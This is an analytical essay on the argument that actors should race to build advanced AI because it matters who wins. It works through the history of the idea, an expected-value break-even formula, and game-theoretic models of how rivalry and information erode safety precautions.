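# Who reaches advanced AI first, as a reason to race

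## What does it mean to race because of who would win?

Several companies and governments are trying to build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work. Some of the people in charge think this could end in disaster. In 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Tan 2025, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*). Their companies kept building advanced AI, and one reason that company leaders and politicians give for building it fast is that someone worse will get there first if they hold back.

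The feared winner is most often an autocracy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, reports that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing advanced AI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the race put "the free world's very survival" at stake. Shortly afterwards he started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a shorter version of the argument from President Donald Trump, who played down calls for a slower pace in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

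Another form of the claim is that a safety-focused company should beat a careless one, which may be in the same city. *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes people who want to speed up the AI labs whose leaders seem likely to make wise decisions. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders were researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them.

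The third form is about values. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reconstructs it as the claim that the United States must develop sufficiently powerful AI before its rivals do if it wants the future to accord with its values. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* combines a "race to achieve global dominance" with a promise that the most advanced AI will protect free speech and "American Values". A religious movement or a communist party could make the same argument for its own values.

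The three forms can favor different winners. If a careless American company beats a careful Chinese one, that is good on the first form and bad on the second.

### The terms

Racing means both developing AI faster and accepting less caution in order to reach advanced AI before a rival. A company that is ahead because it has better engineers is not racing in this sense if it takes as much care as it would have taken anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by motive, so that an actor races when the aim of getting there before others mainly drives its decisions about frontier AI. Such an actor will avoid anything that slows its own work and will try to slow its competitors.

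The preferred winner is the actor someone wants to reach advanced AI first, and the rival is the actor they fear will get there instead. These labels depend on who is speaking, since Beijing's preferred winner is Washington's rival. A winner can be preferable in two different ways. It may have more safety competence, meaning the ability and willingness to build advanced AI without causing a catastrophe. Or it may have good values, meaning it would use an AI it controls in ways that are good for everyone.

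A catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. An aligned system would therefore obey a tyrant who ran it, so solving alignment doesn't settle who should win. Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse, such as permanent rule by one group. People can survive and still find a locked-in future terrible.

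Many writers on racing discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a higher bar than advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, though they accept that a less capable system might produce the same race.

Racing because of who would win is different from racing to get the benefits of advanced AI sooner. If AI that does what people intend could cure diseases and multiply economic growth, then, all else being equal, it is better to have it earlier. That would be true even if only one company in the world were working on AI, or if every developer were equally careful and well-meaning, but in those cases the argument about who wins would no longer apply. The two reasons also support different policies. Denying a rival advanced chips may help the preferred winner arrive first, but it doesn't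 bring the benefits forward, and it delays whatever the rival would have contributed. Official statements tend to blend the two reasons. The White House, for example, promises "human flourishing" and national security from the same victory.

### How the claim became policy

The idea of an AI race entered the literature as a warning. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a lead big enough for world domination, and in 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a "race to the precipice" in which competitors give up safety for speed. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which drew attention in American technology and defence circles. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead; in 2021 a national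 commission under Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending; and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Mateusz dates the claim's present prominence only to 2024, because earlier talk of an "AI race" could mean ordinary economic competition. That year brought Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. By then the claim was also an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls giving up regulation to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and cites a bill that would have barred American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the House passed in May 2025 but which was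 never enacted in that form. On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

### Four assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions underneath the usual case.

The first is that advanced AI is feasible soon. If it were a century off, nobody would have much reason to cut corners now. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues say that estimates have since moved sharply earlier. Opponents of racing grant this premise more readily than the other three.

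The argument for racing also assumes that whoever controls such AI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. On this reasoning, AI that can do most work would let its owner automate most labour, huge numbers of AI systems working together would speed up science, industry and government, and the resulting overwhelming economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without the last step, a lead may be valuable but there is no finishing line. Nobody talks of a race to have the highest GDP, for example. A country that came second could still catch up, and the countries that lost could jointly resist the one that won.

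Racing because of who would win makes sense only if it matters who gets the advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to abolish free elections and make totalitarian control permanent, a form of lock-in. Even a less sinister rival would gravely threaten any country it could dominate.

The last assumption is that others are racing or soon will be, since otherwise there is no urgency. There is little public evidence that states are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models were free to download. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it meant to beat America to superintelligence,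 and they noted that Washington had loosened its own chip controls. But public conduct is weak evidence about a secret programme, and they also cite a press report that people in China have begun to discuss superintelligence. The assumption is easier to accept for companies. Tan cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other labs in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

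Someone who accepts all four assumptions has a strong motive to race, but has not yet shown that racing is the right choice. Mateusz states the missing step as a separate thesis, that racing is the best bet even after rivals react to it. A country can finish ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced. The step is easy to miss because advocates usually treat it as part of the fourth assumption, by saying that China will race whatever America does.

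### Self-interest and the good of the world

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two versions of the claim that it matters who wins. On the self-interested version, a nation should race because losing would be bad for that nation. On the moral version, an actor should race because its victory would be much better for the world. For instance, someone might hold that liberal democracies are substantially less likely to abuse a decisive advantage, either because they would leave other states alone or because they would spread liberal democracy.

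In the two-player model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a catastrophe and 1 − *W* if it loses without one, where *W*, between 0 and 1, is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe reduces both countries' payoffs by *C*. The model includes only the self-interested reason to race, because *W* measures what the loser forfeits and no term covers what happens to third countries. Tan takes the extreme case, assuming that the loser's payoff is about zero because the winner would strip it of sovereignty. This is a strong assumption, since it treats a country that is alive but subordinate as having nothing left to lose.

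In the moral version, the corresponding quantity is the value gap, which is how much worse the future would be if the rival won, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a win by the preferred actor is 1. If a future under the rival would be worth 0.7, the value gap is 0.3. It must count everyone, including the rival's own citizens and people in countries that are not competing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct their paper at the self-interested version of the argument because it is less demanding, requiring only that a state fear for its own security. Its premises do seem less demanding, but every state can use it at once, whereas the moral version can favour only one side. If an American victory really would be far better for humanity, Chinese engineers have a moral reason to want it too.

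In practice, speakers mix self-interested and moral reasons for racing. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website makes the self-interested argument that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the free world is partly moral. The difference matters when deciding who should bear the risk. A nation thinking only of itself can accept a chance of global catastrophe in exchange for a national gain, but moral reasoning requires counting the harm to other countries too.

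### Three tests of success

Whether a race ended well depends on the standard used to judge it. The survival test requires only that no catastrophe occurred. The values test requires that whoever controls the technology uses it well, and the legitimacy test requires that those affected could accept that control as rightful.

Suppose a small, careful company builds advanced AI without accident. It cures diseases and shares the wealth widely, but its directors keep the final say over the technology permanently, without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The company passes the survival and values tests but fails the legitimacy test. If the directors had kept the wealth for themselves, the company would pass only the survival test.

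People who make the three forms of the claim rely on different tests. Those who back a safety-focused company mostly judge by survival, and those who want their own value system to prevail judge by values. Those who want a democracy to win often appeal to legitimacy as well, although its voters are a small share of the people its AI would affect.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known comparison of this way of thinking with its main alternative in a 2021 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He describes a "competition" frame, which focuses on which governments, companies and people are first in line to benefit when AI starts to automate science, and a "caution" frame, which focuses on how the transition happens and holds that the worst outcomes come from haste. In a later Cold Takes piece, he puts the two questions more bluntly as "will the right or the wrong people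 build powerful AI first?" and "will we screw things up and all lose?"

The caution frame rests on a ranking of possible futures. The worst is misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives and sidelines or kills humanity. The next worst is a scramble in which rival coalitions, already armed with hugely advanced technology, try to outgrow or attack one another. A negotiated settlement is better than either, and the best outcome is a long pause for reflection, with the world coordinated enough to put off irreversible steps. On this view, racing makes the two bad outcomes more likely, no matter who is ahead.

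Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition. He thought that helping good guys beat bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal accident, that people are overconfident about who the good guys are, that speeding up one's own side is lucrative and exciting, and that misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to distrust the popularity of the competition frame, but they do not show that it is mistaken, and he put serious weight on both competition and caution. He also noted that someone who cares most about caution might want to move fast now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to take its time later.

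Karnofsky has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* introduces him as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer, which names the same foundation as its main funder, reports that the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

For Karnofsky, how much it matters who builds advanced AI first depends largely on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the winner will probably be able to use the AI as they wish, so it matters enormously who wins. But if it is very hard, a rushed project will have much the same outcome whoever runs it. He pointed to an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, which asked how likely alignment failures were to drastically reduce the value of the future. Answers ranged from below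 5% to above 95% and covered almost everything in between.

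## How much extra risk of catastrophe is a better winner worth?

Karnofsky worries both that the wrong people will win and that everyone will lose, and reducing one risk can increase the other. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but not certain, and who prefers one winner to another, has to decide how much extra danger that preference is worth. An expected-value calculation with five inputs gives an answer.

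### The calculation

On the scale used for the value gap, a catastrophe is worth 0 and a win by the preferred actor is worth 1. A win by the rival without a catastrophe is worth *v*, so the value gap is 1 − *v*. Someone who sets *v* at 0.7 would be indifferent between a certain win for the rival and a gamble with a 70% chance of a win for the preferred actor and a 30% chance of catastrophe.

The preferred actor can race or hold back. If there is no catastrophe, it wins with probability *p* when it races and *q* when it holds back. The probability of a catastrophe is d_race if it races and d_slow if it holds back. d_slow is above zero because the rival may carry on and the preferred actor may still build advanced AI, only more carefully. The calculation uses the same risk whoever wins, which is a simplification.

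Suppose the preferred actor races and there is no catastrophe. It wins with probability *p*, which is worth 1, and loses with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth *v*. The average is *v* + *p*(1 − *v*). In other words, avoiding a catastrophe secures *v* whoever wins, and a win by the preferred actor adds the value gap on top. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives the expected value of each option:

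Racing = (1 − d_race) × (*v* + *p*(1 − *v*))

Holding back = (1 − d_slow) × (*v* + *q*(1 − *v*))

The break-even risk is the level of d_race at which the two options are equally good:

Break-even risk = 1 − (1 − d_slow) × (*v* + *q*(1 − *v*)) / (*v* + *p*(1 − *v*))

Racing is the better choice if its risk is below this level and the worse choice if its risk is above it.

Nobody has measured the inputs below, which only illustrate how the answer changes. Suppose the preferred actor would win 60% of the time if it held back and 90% of the time if it raced, and holding back carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If *v* is 0.5, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Racing is worth 0.95 if it avoids catastrophe, so the two options are equal when racing's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.72 ÷ 0.95, or about 76%. The break-even risk is therefore about 24%. Someone with these beliefs should accept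 any risk of catastrophe below that, up from 10%, in exchange for a 30-point better chance of winning.

| Value of a rival's win (*v*) | Break-even risk if racing raises the chance of winning from 60% to 90% | Break-even risk if racing raises it from 60% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 15% |
| 0 | 40% | 23% |
| −0.5 | 58% | 35% |

A rival's win could turn out in many ways, and *v* is an average over all of them. Averaging loses less information than it might seem to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models a race between states with similarly simple outcomes, points out that any mixture of better and worse results leads to the same conclusions as some single probability of a very good or a catastrophic one.

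### How the inputs change the answer

Under the survival test, every future without a catastrophe counts the same, so *v* is 1 and the break-even risk equals the 10% risk of holding back. A winner's good values therefore justify no extra risk. Someone who applies this test can favor racing only if they think the preferred winner is less likely to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim about its safety competence.

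The values test allows any *v*, and self-interested and moral reasoning tend to produce different ones. Tan's assumption that the loser keeps almost nothing sets *v* near 0, which makes the break-even risk 40%. Someone who cares about everyone's welfare might think that most of what makes life good would exist under either winner and set *v* at 0.9, which would justify less than three percentage points of extra risk.

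The gain in the chance of winning counts as much as the value gap. The extra risk that racing can justify, on top of d_slow, is:

(1 − d_slow) × (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *v*) / (*v* + *p*(1 − *v*))

This expression multiplies the gain in the chance of winning by the value gap, so halving either one roughly halves the extra risk worth taking. With *v* at 0.5, a 30-point gain is worth about 14 points of extra risk, and a ten-point gain is worth about five. If racing doesn't change who wins, no extra risk is worth taking, however terrible the rival is.

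In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, an online discussion among people who worry about AI catastrophe, one commenter argues that hardly anyone ever chooses between a world where only America has advanced AI and one where only China does, though people often picture the choice that way. The commenter thinks a more realistic choice is between American AGI with a Chinese equivalent 6 to 12 months later and the same with a gap of 3 to 6 months. America arrives first in both cases, so the gain in its chance of winning could be close to zero. The longer lead may still be worth something, but it is worth as much as the difference between winning and losing only if those few months are decisive.

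Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing get several inputs wrong. They argue that d_race is higher than supporters assume because racing substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely and partly by leaving technical safety research less chance to work. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without that advantage, a rival's win would be less harmful and the value gap would be smaller.

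They also object to comparing racing only with holding back alone, because they think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would carry much less risk. Suppose an agreement left the preferred actor's chance of winning at 60% but cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. With *v* at 0.5 and a 90% chance of winning the race, the break-even risk would fall from 24% to 20%, so racing can be better than holding back alone but worse than an available agreement.

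Whether a higher *v* favors racing depends on what happens to a country that doesn't race. In the table, holding back makes defeat more likely, so a higher *v*, meaning a milder defeat, makes racing less attractive. When both sides are keeping an agreement, however, a country exposes itself to defeat by breaking it and racing, so a milder defeat makes racing more attractive. This second case applies to the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which sets *v* at 0 by treating defeat by a rival state as no better than nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that a more accurate assumption could make racing somewhat more tempting.

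The higher the baseline risk of catastrophe, the less extra risk a better winner justifies, because who wins matters only if there is no catastrophe. If holding back carried a 50% risk instead of 10%, the 30-point gain in the chance of winning would justify about eight extra percentage points of risk instead of 14. In both cases, that is about 16% of the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. So people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still agree on what fraction of that chance to give up for a better winner.

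### When a rival's win is worse than extinction

*v* can be negative. If the rival's win would be worse than extinction, preventing it justifies far more risk. At *v* = −0.5, with racing raising the chance of winning from 60% to 90%, the break-even risk is about 58%. Someone who believed those numbers should race even if catastrophe were slightly more likely than not.

Some people think that losing could be this bad. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a social impact, writes that a global totalitarian regime could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse, if it were truly perpetual. The philosopher Toby Ord calls an extremely long-lasting regime of this kind an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and counts it as an existential risk, because humanity would survive but lose its chance of a good future. A commenter in *Why is it worse for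 x risk for China to win* suspects that this fear also sways people who say they care only about extinction, even when they think the dystopia unlikely.

A different view, easily confused with this one, also tolerates enormous risk. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Washington and Beijing will race despite a high probability of catastrophe, because they see guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than that risk. A government can reason this way without thinking that defeat is worse than extinction. If a country is certain to lose unless it races, *q* is 0, and if losing is worth as little as catastrophe, *v* is 0 too. The break-even risk is then 100%, since any chance of winning safely is better than none. With *q* still at 0 but *v* at 0.5, the break-even risk falls to about 53%. The argument therefore needs both assumptions, and certain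 defeat is a strong assumption.

For *v* to be negative, a rival's win has to be worse than nothing on average, and in most versions of the argument it has to be permanent. A cruel regime that collapsed after a century would be horrifying for those who lived under it, but someone who cares about the long-run future would probably still prefer it to extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. It is also an overall probability, not the probability that a particular country would impose such a regime if it reached advanced AI first. Caplan used it to warn that people might adopt a world government to manage catastrophic risks, and that this government could then turn totalitarian.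 His worry would apply equally to a preferred winner that came to dominate the world.

Even a small chance of a permanent dystopia can matter a lot. Suppose that a rival's win has a 90% chance of being worth 0.8 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. The average is 0.22, and the break-even risk is about 33%, compared with about 16% if dystopia were impossible. Most of the difference comes from the −5, and nobody has a good way of choosing that number. If the preferred actor might also build a dystopia, its own win is worth less and the value gap is smaller. The commenter who mentioned the fear of dystopia thinks it is legitimate, but doesn't expect the American government to behave well with the same power either.

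The formula stops being a sensible guide when *v* is very negative. If the preferred actor has a 60% chance of winning by holding back and a 90% chance by racing, then once *v* is below −1.5, holding back is worse on average than certain extinction, so racing is the better choice at any level of risk. Below −9, even racing without a catastrophe is worse on average than extinction, so by the formula it would be best to cause a catastrophe on purpose. Anyone who gets that result has much more reason to doubt their *v* than to conclude that extinction would be good.

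### Can anyone measure *v*?

The calculation's obvious weakness is that nobody can measure *v*, which depends on moral views as well as facts. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* takes a fairly utilitarian perspective, judging a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) mainly by how well people's lives go in it. From that perspective, some common reasons for disliking the CCP are less decisive in the long term than they seem. A CCP-led future looks considerably worse to someone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake, even if they agree with the essay on every fact about it.

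The answer also depends on whose future is at stake. In the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" stands for the US government), someone who is neither American nor Chinese asks why American AGI should be better for people like them. One commenter complains that those who call a Chinese win worse seldom say who it would be worse for. For anyone who expects to do better if the rival wins, *v* is above 1. At *v* = 1.2, the break-even risk is about 5%, which is lower than the risk of holding back, so racing would be worth doing only if it made a catastrophe less likely.

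The published numbers are few and informal. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributes perhaps two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and three-fifths to a worse future if there is no such takeover. The participant doesn't estimate the total harm, and only the three-fifths belongs in *v*, because the other two-fifths is a difference in the risk of catastrophe. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a commenter wants people to ask how much safer American AGI would be, and gives 15% and 22% as example risks of catastrophe under America and China. If those numbers were right, a race that made an American win 30 percentage points more likely would reduce the average risk by only about two points, and a slight loss of caution could cancel that reduction.

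People have also tried to say how much risk of destroying the world is tolerable. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, later described the episode to the writer Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Some retellings give the figure as three in a million.

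If Compton really would have stopped at a risk of three in a million, he wasn't weighing expected values. Suppose the bomb made an Allied victory 30 percentage points more likely. A limit that low would then imply that a Nazi victory, compared with an Allied one, was only about a hundred-thousandth as bad as human extinction, which is absurd. He may instead have thought that nobody is entitled to gamble with humanity's survival beyond some tiny probability, whatever the prize. He may also never have set such a limit. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere.

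*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the value that American policymakers put on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. At the same rate, avoiding the 14 extra points of risk in the worked example would be worth $1.4 million a person. This multiplication is probably unreliable for risks so large, and it counts only people who are alive now. Still, anyone who puts *v* at 0.5 can usefully check that number by asking whether raising their side's chance of winning from 60% to 90% is really worth $1.4 million to each person it would affect.

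Anyone who decides whether to race is implicitly making an assumption about *v*, and we can use the formula to work out what it is. Suppose racing would raise the chance of winning from 60% to 90% but double the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Racing is then worthwhile only if *v* is below about 0.64. If racing would raise the risk to just 15%, the threshold is about 0.82. It is easier to argue about whether a rival's win would be that bad than to choose a value for *v* directly.

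### Who bears the extra risk?

Everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe, but a country that wins may keep most of the gains. In Tan's two-player model, each player counts only its own loss from ruin, which is half the loss to both. So even a player that fully accounts for its own possible ruin deploys AGI sooner than a planner acting for both would. In the real world, a catastrophe would also harm billions of people who aren't players.

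Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A citizen of the racing country who puts *v* at 0.5 has a break-even risk of 24%, so they should favor racing. Someone in a third country who expects to live about equally well under either power might put *v* at 0.95. Their break-even risk is about 11%, so they should oppose racing. If a tenth of humanity put *v* at 0.5 and everyone else put it at 0.95, the average would be about 0.9 and the break-even risk would be about 13%.

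Supporters of racing can reply that many bystanders would also suffer if the rival won. A small democracy next door to the rival might have more to fear than the racing country, so its citizens' *v* could be even lower. This is a good reply where it is true, but supporters have to show that it is true of most people exposed to the risk. Even if racing were worth the risk on average, that would not settle whether anyone may impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

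### Do people overrate how bad their rivals are?

Some people who describe the rival have an interest in making it look dangerous. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied AI developers with training data, attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A letter linked from the advertisement warned of China's surging AI capabilities and offered a five-point plan for winning. Wang may have been right about China, but he would have had a reason to publish the letter even if he were wrong.

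People without a commercial interest may be unreliable too. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* has heard the same person, several times, give different reasons for fearing a Chinese win, such as a higher risk of AI takeover in one setting and worse Chinese values in another. The participant guesses that such people usually believe it for some other reason and offer whichever justification they expect to persuade the listener. Another participant said this didn't match their experience. A third suggested that some American AI safety advocates may be partly moved by an instinct that their own nation is good and the other one is bad. These are anecdotes from one small community, though they fit Karnofsky's suspicion that people are too confident about who the good guys are.

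Exaggerating both the value gap and the gain in the chance of winning compounds the error, because the formula multiplies them. Suppose the true value gap is 0.25 and racing would make a win 15 points more likely, but a government believes both numbers are twice as large. It will think racing justifies up to 14 extra points of catastrophe risk, when it justifies fewer than four. Someone disgusted with their own government might instead see only half of a real value gap, and so turn down a race that was worth its risk.

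## What happens when every side reasons this way?

The break-even calculation assumes a single actor facing a fixed danger from racing. But a rival with the same fears can make the same calculation, and the danger then depends on what both decide. Each side may relax its precautions a little because its own calculation supports doing so, then find that the other has relaxed more and that it must do so again to keep up.

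### How enmity sets the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models where this process ends, with *n* teams competing to build an AI so powerful that only first place counts. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

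A team that takes every precaution lowers its score by one point. If μ is 10, differences in skill usually outweigh that point, so a team gains little by being careless. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, is the value gap as each racing team sees it. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

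Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team is then in the same position, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. On the other side, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs ε more risk of disaster. So:

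Gain from cutting safety = ε × *se*/μ

Cost of cutting safety = ε/*n*

Teams keep cutting safety until the two are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk is 75% at *e* = 1, 50% at *e* = 0.5 and zero at *e* = 0.25. The three cases differ only in *e*, which measures how much each team minds the other winning. In the break-even calculation, a large value gap is a reason to accept danger, but when every side believes in such a gap, that belief also creates the danger.

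Neither team gains from this, because each still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution. At *e* = 1 each team's expected payoff is 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both were fully careful. Because enmity is a belief, teams can also run this risk by mistake. If the true value gap were 0.25 but both teams thought it was 1, they would run a 75% risk, whereas accurate beliefs would have led both to take every precaution.

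Adding teams raises the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less often from its own carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended merging projects, as well as reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

### Why knowing more can be worse

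Armstrong and colleagues also found that information raises the risk. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams with μ = 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − (μ × *n*)/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)). If μ is higher, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ). A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would rarely win by being careful. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead, which pushes still stronger teams to do the same. Lower enmity reduces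 the risk much less in this case. As *e* approaches zero, the formula for two teams with μ = 0.5 still gives a risk of about 67%.

When all capabilities are public, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gives up when *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the highest safety level at which the leader is still sure of winning is Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity *e* of 1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. The overall risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*. If μ is above *e*, the formula has an added term, (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

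With public information, the danger comes from close races. With private information, it comes from races in which every team is weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins. As skill matters more, races in which every team is weak become rare much faster than close races do. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 8% with private information and 23% with public information. It is still zero if no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

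In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Today, companies that publish scores on the same benchmarks are probably closer to the case where developers know both their own capabilities and their rivals'.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team can remove all risk if it chooses to, that all teams feel the same enmity and that they cannot bargain. If alignment is very hard, even a fully careful winner might cause a catastrophe, and the risk would start well above zero. The model does show that lower enmity means lower risk in all three information cases.

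### Races for a prize

Developers can race without disliking one another. In the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), they simply want a prize. The race lasts many rounds, and in each one a developer can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners saves money and makes the developer faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but it risks a personal setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whatever strategy is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium.

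If the prize is large and close, speed decides the outcome. Two corner-cutters finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful developers, so they do better on average unless the chance of a setback is above a third. But when developers copy one another, they settle on safe behaviour only if the chance of a setback is above about 78%, because a corner-cutter who meets a careful developer takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up working unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely. Han and colleagues want regulation in this range. Below it they think regulation does harm, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out bystanders.

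If the prize is far off, developers' earnings along the way matter more, and careful strategies usually take over. So a widespread belief that advanced AI is near can start a race by itself.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms share the industry's resources, the more of the total goes to speed and the likelier it is that AGI, once reached, ends in disaster. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out still suffers if somebody else causes a catastrophe,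 so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

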